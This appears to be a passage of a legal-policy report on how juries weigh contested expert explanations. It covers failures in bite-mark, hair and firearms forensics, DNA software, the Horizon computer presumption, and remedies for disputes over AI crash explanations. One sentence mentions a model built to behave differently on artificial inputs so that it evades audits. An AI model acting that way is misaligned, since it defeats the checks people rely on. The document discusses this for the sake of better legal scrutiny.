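None of these experiments asked people to choose between two conflicting causal explanations of the same error after hearing both experts cross-examined. A jury would face that task if a radar supplier's expert blamed the camera and a camera supplier's expert blamed the radar. The four-way choice in the bird experiment comes closest, but its participants were choosing a species rather than a cause, and no witness had to defend a map.

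Cross-examination could make such a choice easier or harder. A lawyer who made an expert predict what the model would do in a new case, and then ran the model, might reduce jurors' false confidence, as the test results did in the loan study. But the opposing expert in Levett and Kovera's mock trial did not help people recognise the better research.

Researchers could plant a known fault in a model, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and test whether mock jurors can identify it as the cause of the model's errors. One expert would name the true cause and another a plausible but false one. Groups of mock jurors would watch both experts answer questions, then deliberate. If the researchers did not know the true cause, they could measure only which expert was more persuasive.

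## What happened when courts judged contested forensic methods?

Nobody has yet asked mock jurors to choose between two experts who explain the same planted fault differently, but criminal trials have accidentally produced a similar test. For decades, forensic examiners assured juries that a bite, a hair or a bullet tied the defendant to the crime, and DNA tests later proved some of them wrong. Researchers can check whether the judge or jury in those cases noticed how little evidence supported the expert's confidence.

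### Bite marks and hairs

In bite-mark analysis, a forensic dentist compares a mark on a victim's skin with a mould of the suspect's teeth. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court allowed this evidence while accepting that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. It reasoned that the factfinder could judge the fit from the photographs and models. Other courts then cited the decision when they admitted bite-mark evidence.

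In 1987 a dentist told a Texas jury that the chance of anyone other than Steven Chaney having left a bite mark on a murdered man's arm was one in a million. No research supported that figure. Nine witnesses placed Chaney elsewhere, but the jury convicted him. The dentist later withdrew the opinion, and the state's highest criminal court declared Chaney innocent in 2018.

In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the National Academies found no proof that bite marks are unique or that skin records them accurately. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the White House, described a test in which 39 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries. They agreed unanimously in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion. In the few studies that measured accuracy,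 examiners typically made false matches more than 10 per cent of the time.

Hair examiners compared the colour, thickness and pigment of hairs under a microscope. At Santae Tribble's murder trial in Washington in 1980, the prosecutor told jurors that there was perhaps one chance in ten million that a hair from the killer's stocking mask came from someone other than Tribble. DNA tests in 2012 showed that one of the 13 hairs in the mask came from a dog and none came from Tribble, who had spent more than 25 years in prison.

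In 2002, FBI scientists ran DNA tests on 80 hairs that examiners had linked to a particular person, and found that nine of them (11 per cent) came from somebody else. In 2015 the FBI and the Justice Department, working with two defence organisations, published the first results of a review of old testimony. They found that 26 of 28 examiners had overstated the evidence, in 257 of 268 trials (96 per cent). This affected 33 of the 35 defendants who were sentenced to death. The review counted exaggerated testimony, not how often hairs were matched to the wrong person.

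*Daubert* should have exposed such methods after 1993, but it did so only occasionally. In 1995 Frank Seay, a federal judge in Oklahoma, found hair comparison unreliable while reviewing the case of Ron Williamson, who was on death row. The appeals court ordered a new trial on other grounds and said that Seay had applied the wrong test to a state conviction. DNA testing cleared Williamson in 1999. That year, Kentucky's supreme court held that judges could take the reliability of hair comparison for granted.

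DeVito and Jurs, in *Scientific Models and Computer Tiers*, blame decisions of this kind on habit, courts' reliance on one another's rulings, and a lack of serious inquiry into the methods. According to the 2009 report, judges rarely excluded or limited forensic experts whom prosecutors called.

The juries in these cases did no better than the judges, but exonerations cannot show how often juries fail. A jury that recognized that a bite-mark expert's testimony was unreliable would have acquitted, and nobody would have had a reason to retest the evidence.

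### Matching a bullet to a gun

Firearms examiners fire test shots from a suspect's gun and compare the bullets or cartridge cases with those from the crime scene. Under the theory Fader (2023) explains in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, some marks, such as the number of grooves, appear on every bullet from a given model of gun. Others are shared by guns from one production run, because the same worn tool shaped them. The remaining marks are supposed to be unique to one gun, and a match depends on them.

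The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) tells its members to declare a match when there is "sufficient agreement" between the marks. It defines this as agreement so close that it is a "practical impossibility" for another gun to have made the marks. It does not specify how many marks must agree, or how to tell a mark unique to one gun from one shared by a whole production run. Scott McVeigh, the examiner in the Maryland case, could not give the smallest number of matching marks he had ever relied on.

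Courts readily accepted firearm matches for about a century. As late as 2007, a federal court in Georgia let an examiner claim 100 per cent certainty. After the National Academies began to criticise the method in 2008, judges restricted how examiners could word their conclusions. Some allowed "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty", and one allowed only "more likely than not". In a mock-juror study by Brandon Garrett and colleagues, such changes in wording made little difference to verdicts unless the examiner said only that the gun could not be excluded.

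### Black-box studies and the "inconclusive" answer

Researchers can measure how often examiners are wrong by testing them on samples whose source the researchers know. This is called a black-box study because it records the examiners' answers without asking how they reached them. The measured error rate depends heavily on the study's design. In one study of 697 examiners, each bullet had come from one of ten gun barrels, and the examiners had test bullets from all ten, so each one had a match. They matched 10,447 of 10,455 bullets correctly and gave no firm answer on the other eight.

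This is a closed-set test, because every bullet has a match in the set and the examiner knows it. The examiner can then do much of the matching by elimination. In real cases, the gun that fired the bullet may not be among those the examiner has. An open-set test includes bullets whose gun is missing from the set.

The US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory ran an open-set study with 218 examiners in 2014, and PCAST considered it the first with an appropriate design. In 2,180 of the comparisons, the two samples came from different guns. Examiners wrongly declared a match 22 times and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. Three ways of handling the inconclusive answers produce very different error rates:

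| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | Calculation | Rate of error |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 22 ÷ 2,180 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 ÷ 1,445 | 1.5% |
| Errors | 757 ÷ 2,180 | 34.7% |

Examiners defend the first row by arguing that "inconclusive" is the only honest answer when the marks are poor. David Faigman, a law professor who testified for the defence in Maryland, preferred the last row because every comparison had a right answer. When he counted inconclusive answers as errors in a second Ames study, completed in 2020, the overall error rate for bullets was 53 per cent.

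None of the rows shows how often examiners declare a false match in ordinary casework, which is the figure a jury in a criminal trial needs. The examiners in the study knew that researchers were testing them and that "inconclusive" would not count against them. If they had declared a match in one in ten of those 735 doubtful comparisons, they would have made about 96 false matches in all, or 4.4 per cent. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches, so the average may also be a poor guide to the error rate of the examiner testifying in court.

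In the first Ames study, an "inconclusive" result was strong evidence that the samples came from different guns. Examiners gave that answer in about 1 per cent of comparisons when the samples came from the same gun and 34 per cent when they came from different guns. In the second Ames study, the figures for bullets were 20.5 and 65.3 per cent, so an inconclusive result still favoured the defendant.

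### Abruquah v. State

In August 2012, somebody shot Ivan Aguirre-Herrera in the Maryland house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. Police found a Taurus revolver that Abruquah admitted owning. The examiner, McVeigh, told the jury without qualification that this gun had fired four bullets and a fragment from the scene. In another Maryland case, in April 2018, the year of Abruquah's second trial, the federal judge Paul Grimm had allowed McVeigh to say only that the marks were consistent with the gun.

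Maryland's supreme court reversed the conviction by four votes to three in June 2023. Chief Justice Matthew Fader, writing for the majority, accepted that the method can reliably show whether marks are consistent with a particular gun, but concluded that the studies did not show it can support an unqualified statement that the gun fired the bullet. As in *Joiner*, the objection was that the expert's opinion went further than the data.

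Fader regarded the low rate of false matches as the best argument for the evidence, but doubted that it applied to casework. In the second Ames study, the false-match rate for bullets was 0.7 per cent, or 10.13 per cent if one also counted the answers in which examiners thought the marks were almost good enough for a match. McVeigh had testified that the method's repeatability was "not in question", but examiners given the same bullets a second time chose the same category for only 79 per cent of matching sets and 65 per cent of non-matching sets. A second examiner agreed with the first on only 31 per cent of the non-matching sets.

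The safeguards looked weak. The second examiner who confirms each match knows what the first one concluded. James Hamby, the State's most experienced witness, had not known a second examiner to disagree in nearly 50 years of casework. He meant this as praise, but the Ames results make it look more like a sign that the check does not work. Accuracy also varied by make of gun. Examiners correctly matched 89.7 per cent of same-gun sets from Beretta pistols but only 56.6 per cent of those from Rugers, and the court had little information about Taurus revolvers.

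Justice Steven Gould, in dissent, thought the relevant figure was how reliable examiners are when they reach a definite conclusion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Maryland Supreme Court limits gun ballistics evidence in criminal proceedings*. That figure is in the second row of the table, and using it is reasonable if examiners are as cautious at work as in a study. AFTE endorsed the dissent. For-Sci-Law's *Maryland Supreme Court Resists "Unqualified" Firearms-toolmark Testimony* (2023) pointed out that the court required a qualification without saying what it should contain.

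Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a Maryland appeals court approved testimony that a single unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of evidence from two crime scenes. In an opinion on the Maryland Courts website, the judges reversed a man's convictions over a shooting that killed two people, because they were not satisfied that the examiner's unqualified opinion had been harmless. But Mealey's *Maryland Appeals Court Finds Abruquah II Toolmark Ruling Doesn't Mandate New Trial* (2026) reports a July ruling that a change in the law after the verdict did not entitle another convicted man to a new trial, because his lawyer had been on notice that the evidence was in dispute. Whether a prisoner benefits from better science may therefore depend on what a lawyer did at the time.

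A trial judge in Washington, DC, had already found insufficient evidence that examiners can reliably identify a particular gun. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) opens with that case. Federal judges more often let the examiner testify but limit the wording of the testimony. In *US v. Graham* (2024), a U.S. district judge refused to exclude the examiner but relied on the amended Rule 702 to require the Justice Department's standard language, which forbids examiners from claiming to have ruled out every other gun.

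### DNA software and its source code

Courts have been much more willing to trust programs that interpret mixed DNA, a technique known as probabilistic genotyping. In *Gissantaner*, the decision described earlier, STRmix analysed a mixture of three people's DNA from a gun. It calculated that the DNA evidence was 49 million times more likely if Daniel Gissantaner was one of the three than if he was not. His share would have been about 7 per cent of the DNA. In 2016 PCAST had found adequate support for such programs only where the person contributed at least 20 per cent of a three-person mixture.

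The trial judge excluded the result in 2019. The appeals court reversed in 2021, relying partly on later tests that covered smaller shares. DeVito and Jurs criticize the appeals court for asking only whether anyone *could* test the program and for not requiring peer reviewers to be independent of its developers. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court in Pennsylvania also admitted DNA-mixture results based on validation studies.

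Validation on samples of known origin is a better basis than anything the bite-mark dentists had. However, it shows only how the program performs on samples like those tested, and a programming error may affect only rare ones. Defendants have therefore asked for the source code. New York's highest court held in *People v. Wakefield* (2022) that disclosing the code of a program called TrueAllele was unnecessary because the program had been validated. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), however, a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of the same program's code under strict confidentiality.

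DeVito and Jurs found only that one disclosure order, but there has been at least one other. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's laboratory to hand over the code of its own program. The defence expert who read it reported that the program silently dropped some data from its calculations. The laboratory said this did not materially affect its results. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence in that case.

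DeVito and Jurs propose three levels of scrutiny for evidence from machines. Judges would admit results from systems whose workings experts can explain, admit results from proprietary programs only if the other side could examine the code, and exclude all results from neural networks. The last rule is clear when a prosecutor offers a network's output as proof of guilt, but it doesn't help when the network itself caused the injury and the jury has to decide why it failed. Source code would not settle that question either, since a network's behaviour depends mostly on its learned values. A working copy of the model would be more useful.

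### When the law presumes that the computer was right

In the DNA cases, the party using the software had to show that it worked. Prosecutors in England and Wales don't have to do this at the outset, because courts presume that mechanical instruments and computers were working properly at the time unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes this presumption.

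Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer evidence unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. The Post Office had wanted the repeal, according to the Law Gazette. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) criticises the Commission for reasoning from simple devices such as breath testers.

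Horizon, the accounting system in *Bates v Post Office*, linked thousands of branches. The Law Gazette reports that between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 branch operators of theft, fraud or false accounting based on its figures. The presumption that computers work correctly allowed defendants to bring contrary evidence, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held that evidence. Seema Misra blamed Horizon for a shortfall at her Surrey branch, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for the system's records. At her trial in 2010, a Fujitsu engineer vouched for Horizon. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, and Parliament overturned most of the remaining Horizon convictions in 2024.

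Not every jury accepted the Horizon evidence. Suzanne Palmer, who ran a branch in Essex, told the public inquiry that jurors at her trial had asked what she was supposed to do if she disagreed with Horizon's figures. Asking this required no knowledge of software. The Post Office's witness could not answer, and the jury acquitted her.

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026 the justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted that it can be an "enormous obstacle" for defendants (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). She warned that a broad repeal could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because text messages, medical records and licensing printouts are all computer evidence.

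A month later Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a clause to abolish the presumption. It would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This would largely have met the minister's objection, since few people dispute a printout of a driving licence. But the government preferred to change the procedural rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew the clause, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the Horizon victims, pointed out that courts in France, Germany and India still function with stricter rules on computer evidence. Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer's mistake could prove it without proper access to the system.

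The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) describe the resulting draft, a modest set of rules to make parties comply with existing conditions on hearsay from computers. One condition is that when a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, somebody must prove that the information was accurate. The committee approved the draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Its *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June, did not include the draft rules. Even if the draft becomes law, it will leave the presumption in place.

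The presumption is especially awkward when the case is about the alleged fault itself. A person who says that a car's software failed to brake would face a legal assumption that it had worked, whereas under the new European directive on defective products, courts can presume the defect instead.

### How far the comparison holds

An expert who explains why a model erred may be in much the same position as the bite-mark dentist. After testifying that a suspect's teeth made a mark, a dentist ordinarily never found out whether that was true, so decades of experience made dentists more confident without making them more accurate. An engineer who uses a heat map to attribute a missed obstacle to glare gets no correction either. Looking closely at a bite-mark picture or a heat map shows a pattern, but not whether the pattern identifies the cause. The court in *Marx* was nonetheless reassured that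 the factfinder could look at the pictures, and a judge might be reassured by a heat map for the same reason.

Another shared weakness is that people with a stake in a method often do the testing. Members of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) review the articles in its journal, largely for whether they conform to the association's own theory. Hamby said that the industry had asked for its proficiency tests to be as cheap as possible, and examiners rarely if ever fail them. Researchers who invent an explanation method also tend to choose the tests for it, though outsiders have published many of the critical results on saliency maps and SHAP. Courts had no comparable literature on bite marks in 1975.

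The biggest difference is that an expert can rerun a preserved model. A bite mark heals or decays, so a second dentist can only offer another opinion on the same photographs. Replaying the crash frame will also usually give the same answer every time, whereas the Ames examiners did not always reach the same conclusion about the same bullets.

Engineers can also plant faults to test a method, but the firearms studies show how such a test can understate the method's error rate. In the earlier example, a method named the wrong sensor in 40 of 200 simulated approaches. That was a closed-set test, because the fault always lay in the radar or the camera. If the engineers add 100 approaches in which both sensors work and a badly set threshold stops the car from braking, a method that can only choose between sensors will be wrong in all of them. Its error rate will rise from 20 per cent to 47 per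 cent (140 of 300). If the engineers let the method answer "cannot tell", they will also have to decide how to count inconclusive answers, which is disputed in firearms testing too.

The different results for Berettas and Rugers suggest that a method that finds planted faults in one network may do much worse on another kind of network, so a court will need results for a model close to the one in dispute. Planted faults are also likely to be cleaner than real ones, and Fader raised the same doubt about bullets fired for a study.

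None of this helps a party who cannot get the model. Fader noted that a defendant will almost never have the best evidence against a firearms match, which is bullets from other guns in the same production run. The Post Office defendants had a harder problem, because the system that could have cleared them belonged to the prosecutor. In a crash case the carmaker usually holds the software, so whether the plaintiff can replay the error depends on what the court orders the carmaker to disclose. A heat map computed on a similar public model needs no such order, so the weaker evidence may be easier to bring to court.

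## What would help a jury test such an explanation?

Courts could make the stronger evidence easier to get. The best tests of an explanation require the software that made the error, so an obvious remedy is to keep a copy and let both sides use it.

### Keeping the model and letting both sides run it

Companies replace their models often, so somebody has to save the old version, perhaps before anyone has sued. Storing a model's learned values costs little compared with training it. Keeping the copy runnable is harder, because it needs suitable hardware, and a company that updates its software every few weeks would have many versions to maintain. The inputs have to be saved too. Event data recorders, the crash recorders in most new American cars, log things like speed and braking but not what the software detected, so an expert could have a working recorder and still lack the inputs needed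 to replay the failure.

The plaintiff then needs access to records of the system, and parties can already request logs, parameters and validation records under the ordinary rules. But in written testimony on draft Rule 707 for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Robert Friedman, a partner at the law firm King & Spalding, expected parties to fight over trade secrets, whether requests were excessive, and whether anyone could reproduce the outputs in a controlled environment. Those disputes could continue past the deadline for challenging experts. Another lawyer, William Carlucci, thought it impractical to hand over all of a model's training data. Mark Abramowitz, whose firm broadly supported the rule, asked whether OpenAI would have to disclose its source code when another company's product relied on ChatGPT.

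A court could order that both sides be allowed to run the preserved copy of the driving model, because an expert can replay a crash without seeing the source code or the training data. The carmaker could keep the copy in its own laboratory, where each side's expert would submit altered camera frames and receive the outputs. If both sides also received a record of every run, an expert who had tried twenty edits could not easily report only one.

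An expert who receives only a model's outputs can't patch activations and couldn't easily detect a model like the one Slack and colleagues built, which behaved differently on artificial inputs. A judge who suspected such behavior would have to allow deeper access under strict secrecy, as in the Toyota litigation.

Nobody seems to have tested whether such access improves verdicts. It would strengthen cross-examination, but research on the effects of cross-examination is divided. *Individual versus group decision making* found that questions exposing flaws in weak science helped mock jurors, partly by making deliberation more productive. *Mock Juror Perceptions of Forensics* found that cross-examining a firearms examiner did not change verdicts. Access also lets the other side's expert run the same frame and report a different result, which mock jurors have found more persuasive than a lecture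 on method.

### Finding planted faults first

A judge could also require an expert to show that a method finds known faults before using it on the disputed one. No rule of evidence demands this, but Rule 702 puts the burden of showing reliability on the party offering the expert, and a judge could set the test as part of the pre-trial schedule. In the car case it might work like this:

1. An engineer whom both sides accept makes 20 copies of the preserved software and plants one fault in each.
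2. For each copy, the engineer finds a scene in which the copy fails to brake and the original software brakes.
3. The expert receives the copies and scenes without the list of faults, and for each one names a cause or answers "cannot tell".
4. The engineer marks the answers and gives both sides the results.
5. The expert applies the method to the disputed crash.

Suppose the expert finds 14 of the 20 faults. The results below are invented.

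| Planted fault | Copies | Right cause | Wrong cause | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkened camera image | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakened radar signal | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Filter that discards stationary objects | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Training data without side-on vehicles | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 4 | 2 |

The expert would probably tell the jury that the method is right 70 per cent of the time, but with only 20 copies tested, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. The rate for the disputed kind of fault matters more than the average. If the plaintiff claims that Tesla trained its software on too few examples of side-on vehicles, the relevant result is one success in five, and a judge might well exclude the method for that claim but admit it for a claim about a radar fault.

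Suppose also that the expert blamed the camera in all four wrong answers. The expert then found every camera fault, but was right only five of the nine times he or she blamed the camera, or 56 per cent. A jury that hears "the camera failed" needs to know that figure, and also that it holds on the road only if the four kinds of fault are equally common there.

The set should also include a few unaltered copies that missed an obstacle because of thick fog, not a software fault. Otherwise the expert knows that every copy contains a fault and can identify some of the faults by elimination, as the firearms examiners could in their closed-set tests.

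The cost of deliberately creating a fault depends on the fault. Darkening an image or adding a filter is a simple edit. Removing side-on vehicles from the training data means training the model again, which for a large model could cost more than the case is worth. Engineers could instead train the finished model further to make it worse at recognizing side-on vehicles, but a fault made that way may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

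The requirement could therefore shut out injured people who cannot afford it. The carmaker has the tools, so a judge could order it to produce the faulty copies and divide the cost later. It would also be a mistake to set one pass mark for all cases. Jurors in earlier experiments made better-calibrated judgements when they knew how often examiners were right, so a judge could admit a method with a middling score and make sure the jury is told the score. An expert who only erases a reflection and reports that the car braked needs less of this, because the run directly shows whether the car brakes without the reflection.

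### Experts the court chooses

The judge could appoint the engineer who plants the faults as an expert. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 allows this on the court's own initiative or at a party's request. The expert must tell both sides the findings, and either side may question the expert before trial and cross-examine the expert at trial. In most civil cases the parties pay, in shares the judge decides. The judge may also choose whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the expert.

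Judges seldom use the rule. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed judges around 1990, only about one in five had ever appointed an expert. Many judges thought expert evidence should normally be left to the adversary system, and some recognized the need for an expert too late to appoint one.

The best-known success with court-appointed experts concerned general causation. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the research. After about two years they reported that it did not support a link between the implants and the diseases at issue. The review was slow, but it served thousands of cases. A single car crash would rarely justify the expense of such a review, but a software fault shared by a million cars might.

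Jurors might simply defer to a court-appointed expert, since they lean on credentials when testimony is complex and being chosen by the judge is an impressive credential. In 2012, Christopher Robertson and David Yokum tested a related idea, the "blind" expert, whom an intermediary hires so that the expert does not know which side is asking. They showed 275 mock jurors a video of a staged malpractice trial. A blind expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that called the expert. This suggests that jurors value independence, but it does not show that they reach more accurate verdicts. If a neutral expert misread a saliency map, the jury might be harder to correct than if a party's expert had misread it.

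Judges can also have the parties' experts testify together, a practice that Australian courts developed and English courts later adopted. The experts usually meet beforehand and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. At trial, they answer the judge's questions and sometimes each other's. In the dispute between the radar supplier and the camera supplier, the joint statement alone would be useful, because the experts would have to write down that they had used different baselines. Courts have used the format almost entirely in trials without juries, so there is little evidence of how jurors would respond, and they might side with the more confident expert. An American judge could order the joint statement, which requires a meeting and a few pages, and keep the ordinary order of witnesses.

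### Notes, questions and checklists

Letting jurors take notes and ask questions might also help. Lorek et al. (2019) cite a consistent finding that mock jurors who take notes recall more of a trial. Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, describe an experiment that randomly assigned note-taking and juror questions to 75 civil and 85 criminal trials. Heuer and Penrod (1996), in *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking*, reviewed this and an earlier experiment and reported no harmful consequences. According to The Jury Expert, a journal for trial consultants, jurors asked between 2.3 and 5.1 questions per trial on average, less than one an hour, and felt better informed. That feeling may not reflect understanding, since people who used Shapley values in the loan study also felt that they understood the model until they saw their test scores.

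The DNA experiment by Hans and colleagues measured understanding directly. It also tested four aids, as the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) explains. The researchers divided 60 eight-person juries into six groups of ten. One group had no aids and the others had various combinations of these:

- paper for notes;
- the right to send questions to a DNA expert through the judge;
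- a checklist that led jurors through the DNA evidence one question at a time;
- a notebook with the experts' slides, a glossary and the checklist.

In *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004), none of the groups with aids understood the evidence significantly better than the group without them, before or after deliberation. In other comparisons, jurors with the notebook scored higher on two of the tests than jurors without one, and jurors with the checklist scored higher on another. Jurors who used the checklist also did better than those who had it and ignored it, but this may be because keener jurors both use checklists and learn more. Dann, Hans and Kaye call the results "a mixed picture". With only ten juries in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

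Jurors used questions less than any other aid, and only 22 per cent of those who could ask one did so. This is a pity, because a question can reveal a worry that the lawyers did not anticipate. A quarter of the mock jurors thought somebody had probably contaminated the hair samples, although neither side had suggested it. Jurors in a software trial might similarly suspect a hacker.

A checklist is the cheapest aid that showed any sign of working. For the brake case it might read:

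1. Did the expert run the version of the software that was in the car? If not, the result concerns different software.
2. Did one change to the recorded scene make the car brake?
3. Did a similar change elsewhere in the scene make no difference? If it also made the car brake, perhaps any edit would have done so.
4. Did the other side's expert get the same results?
5. Could the carmaker reasonably have designed the car to brake in the original scene?
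6. Would braking have prevented the injury?

The third question would prompt jurors to look for a missing comparison, and the fourth might expose an effect that nobody else could reproduce. The main difficulty is agreeing on the wording. A plaintiff who relies on the consumer-expectations test would object to most of this list, because jurors applying that test need not know why the car failed. A carmaker would want any "no" answer to end the case. Some jurors in the DNA study complained of too much technical detail on points that nobody really disputed, so a judge might help jurors as much as these questions would by making the parties agree on those points before trial.

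### Warnings and lessons

A warning from the judge is the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. New Jersey gives jurors a detailed instruction about the weaknesses of eyewitness memory. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested it on 335 mock jurors who watched a 35-minute murder trial with either a weak or a strong eyewitness identification. The odds of a conviction were about two and a half times as high with a standard instruction as with New Jersey's. But the New Jersey instruction did not make jurors better at telling weak identifications from strong ones.

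General scepticism may be tolerable in a criminal trial, where courts would rather err in the defendant's favour, but in a civil case about software it would mostly hurt the plaintiff. A warning that "explanations of AI may be unreliable" would reduce jurors' confidence in a careful replay as well as in a heat map.

More specific teaching has worked better. Researchers made a short video that explained fingerprint examination and which statements an examiner may make under US Justice Department guidelines. FIU News' *Juries that don’t understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison* describes two experiments with the video. In one, people who had watched it rated improper testimony, and the expert who gave it, lower. In the other, which used a 45-minute mock trial, people who had not seen the video rated good and bad testimony alike, while the video helped viewers tell them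 apart.

The video gave jurors a concrete rule for spotting an overclaim. A lesson on AI explanations could do the same. For example, it could tell jurors that an expert who has run the software may say that erasing a reflection made the car brake, but that a heat map alone cannot show that the car "ignored" the Tahoe. There is not yet an official guideline on what such experts may claim, so the parties would have to settle the content for each trial. Patent cases offer a partial precedent, since many federal judges show jurors a Federal Judicial Center video about the patent system. In 2005, the National Institute of Justice described tutorials for jurors and court-appointed experts as "ripe for evaluation". A short written tutorial would take little more effort than a warning, and researchers could test it in a mock trial where they know the true cause of the error.

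### Models simple enough to read

Some scholars would rather avoid the need for these explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin reasoned that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model.

Rudin's favourite example is a short list of rules that predicts a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. The rules were about as accurate on data from Florida as COMPAS, a proprietary program that some American courts use. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), Garrett and Rudin argue that defendants should not have to accept opaque AI in criminal cases, and that the supposed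 trade-off between accuracy and clarity is largely a myth in that setting.

The argument for interpretable models is strong for tables of facts about people, but much weaker for camera images. Nobody has written a short list of rules that recognises a parked car at night as well as a neural network does. A law that required interpretable models everywhere could make cars easier to explain but worse at avoiding crashes. Supporters of opaque systems also argue that thorough validation can justify trusting them, as with the DNA software.

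Even a perfectly readable model leaves room for dispute. In the brake example, the car brakes if the larger of two readings reaches 0.5. Everyone can follow that rule, but the radar and camera experts could still blame different sensors. Interpretability removes the question of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but leaves open which reading should have been higher and whether 0.5 was a reasonable threshold. Lay people also struggled to use the eight-number formula for apartment prices, so a juror may be unable to follow a model that an engineer can read. And a rule about future models does not help someone already injured by an opaque one, except perhaps by supporting an argument that the company should have chosen a simpler design.

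### Following the experts' consensus

Edward Cheng, an evidence scholar at Vanderbilt University, objects to asking lay people to judge science at all. In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), Cheng proposes replacing *Daubert* with deference. Judges and jurors would decide what the relevant community of experts believes and accept that, instead of deciding for themselves whether a scientific claim is true. Jurors are used to working out who knows what, and Cheng thinks identifying what experts believe is much closer to their abilities than judging the science.

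The rule would work quite well against a bad use of a saliency map. A juror doesn't need to understand gradients to learn that researchers widely warn against treating such a map as proof of a cause. The rule would also have spared jurors in the Roundup cases from choosing between experts on whether a chemical causes cancer in general, if scientists had reached a settled view.

Relying on expert consensus is weakest on specific causation. No community of experts has a view about why a car missed a Tahoe on a particular night, and the only people who have studied the question may be the witnesses. Experts could agree that a replay is a sound method and still disagree about whether this replay was realistic. Without a consensus, the party with the burden of proof would presumably lose.

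Another objection is that somebody must decide who belongs to the expert community. If the relevant experts on bite marks had been the dentists who practised bite-mark analysis, jurors would have had to defer to them. A wider community that included statisticians would have given a different answer, but the parties would dispute its boundaries as they now dispute reliability. Deference would also take part of the decision away from the jury, and many Americans regard trial by jury as a constitutional right as well as a way of finding facts.

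### Shifting the burden of proof

The European Union takes a different approach, changing who loses when nobody can explain the error. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but gets two kinds of help.

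Disclosure is one thing that would help. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must be able to protect trade secrets. It can also require a party to present the evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost is reasonable. That power could be useful to an American plaintiff who receives a hard drive full of logs.

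The other is a set of presumptions:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
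| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The last row matters most for machine learning. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives machine learning as an example, in its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front), of the complexity that courts should consider. The recitals also say that a claimant need not explain an AI system's particular characteristics, or how these make the causal link harder to prove.

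Suppose the car in the brake example goes on sale in Germany in January 2027 and injures a passer-by. If the carmaker refuses to disclose the logs, the court presumes a defect. If the carmaker discloses everything and the victim's expert still can't say why the network gave a score of 0.4, the victim can argue that proof is excessively difficult. The victim must then show only that a defect is likely. This is a real help to victims in Germany, where a judge normally has to be fully convinced, but it may help less in Ireland, where civil claims already need only be more likely than not.

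Opacity can help the carmaker too. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and a carmaker might argue this about a strange gap in what a network had learned. Countries may choose not to allow this defence. Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will keep it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

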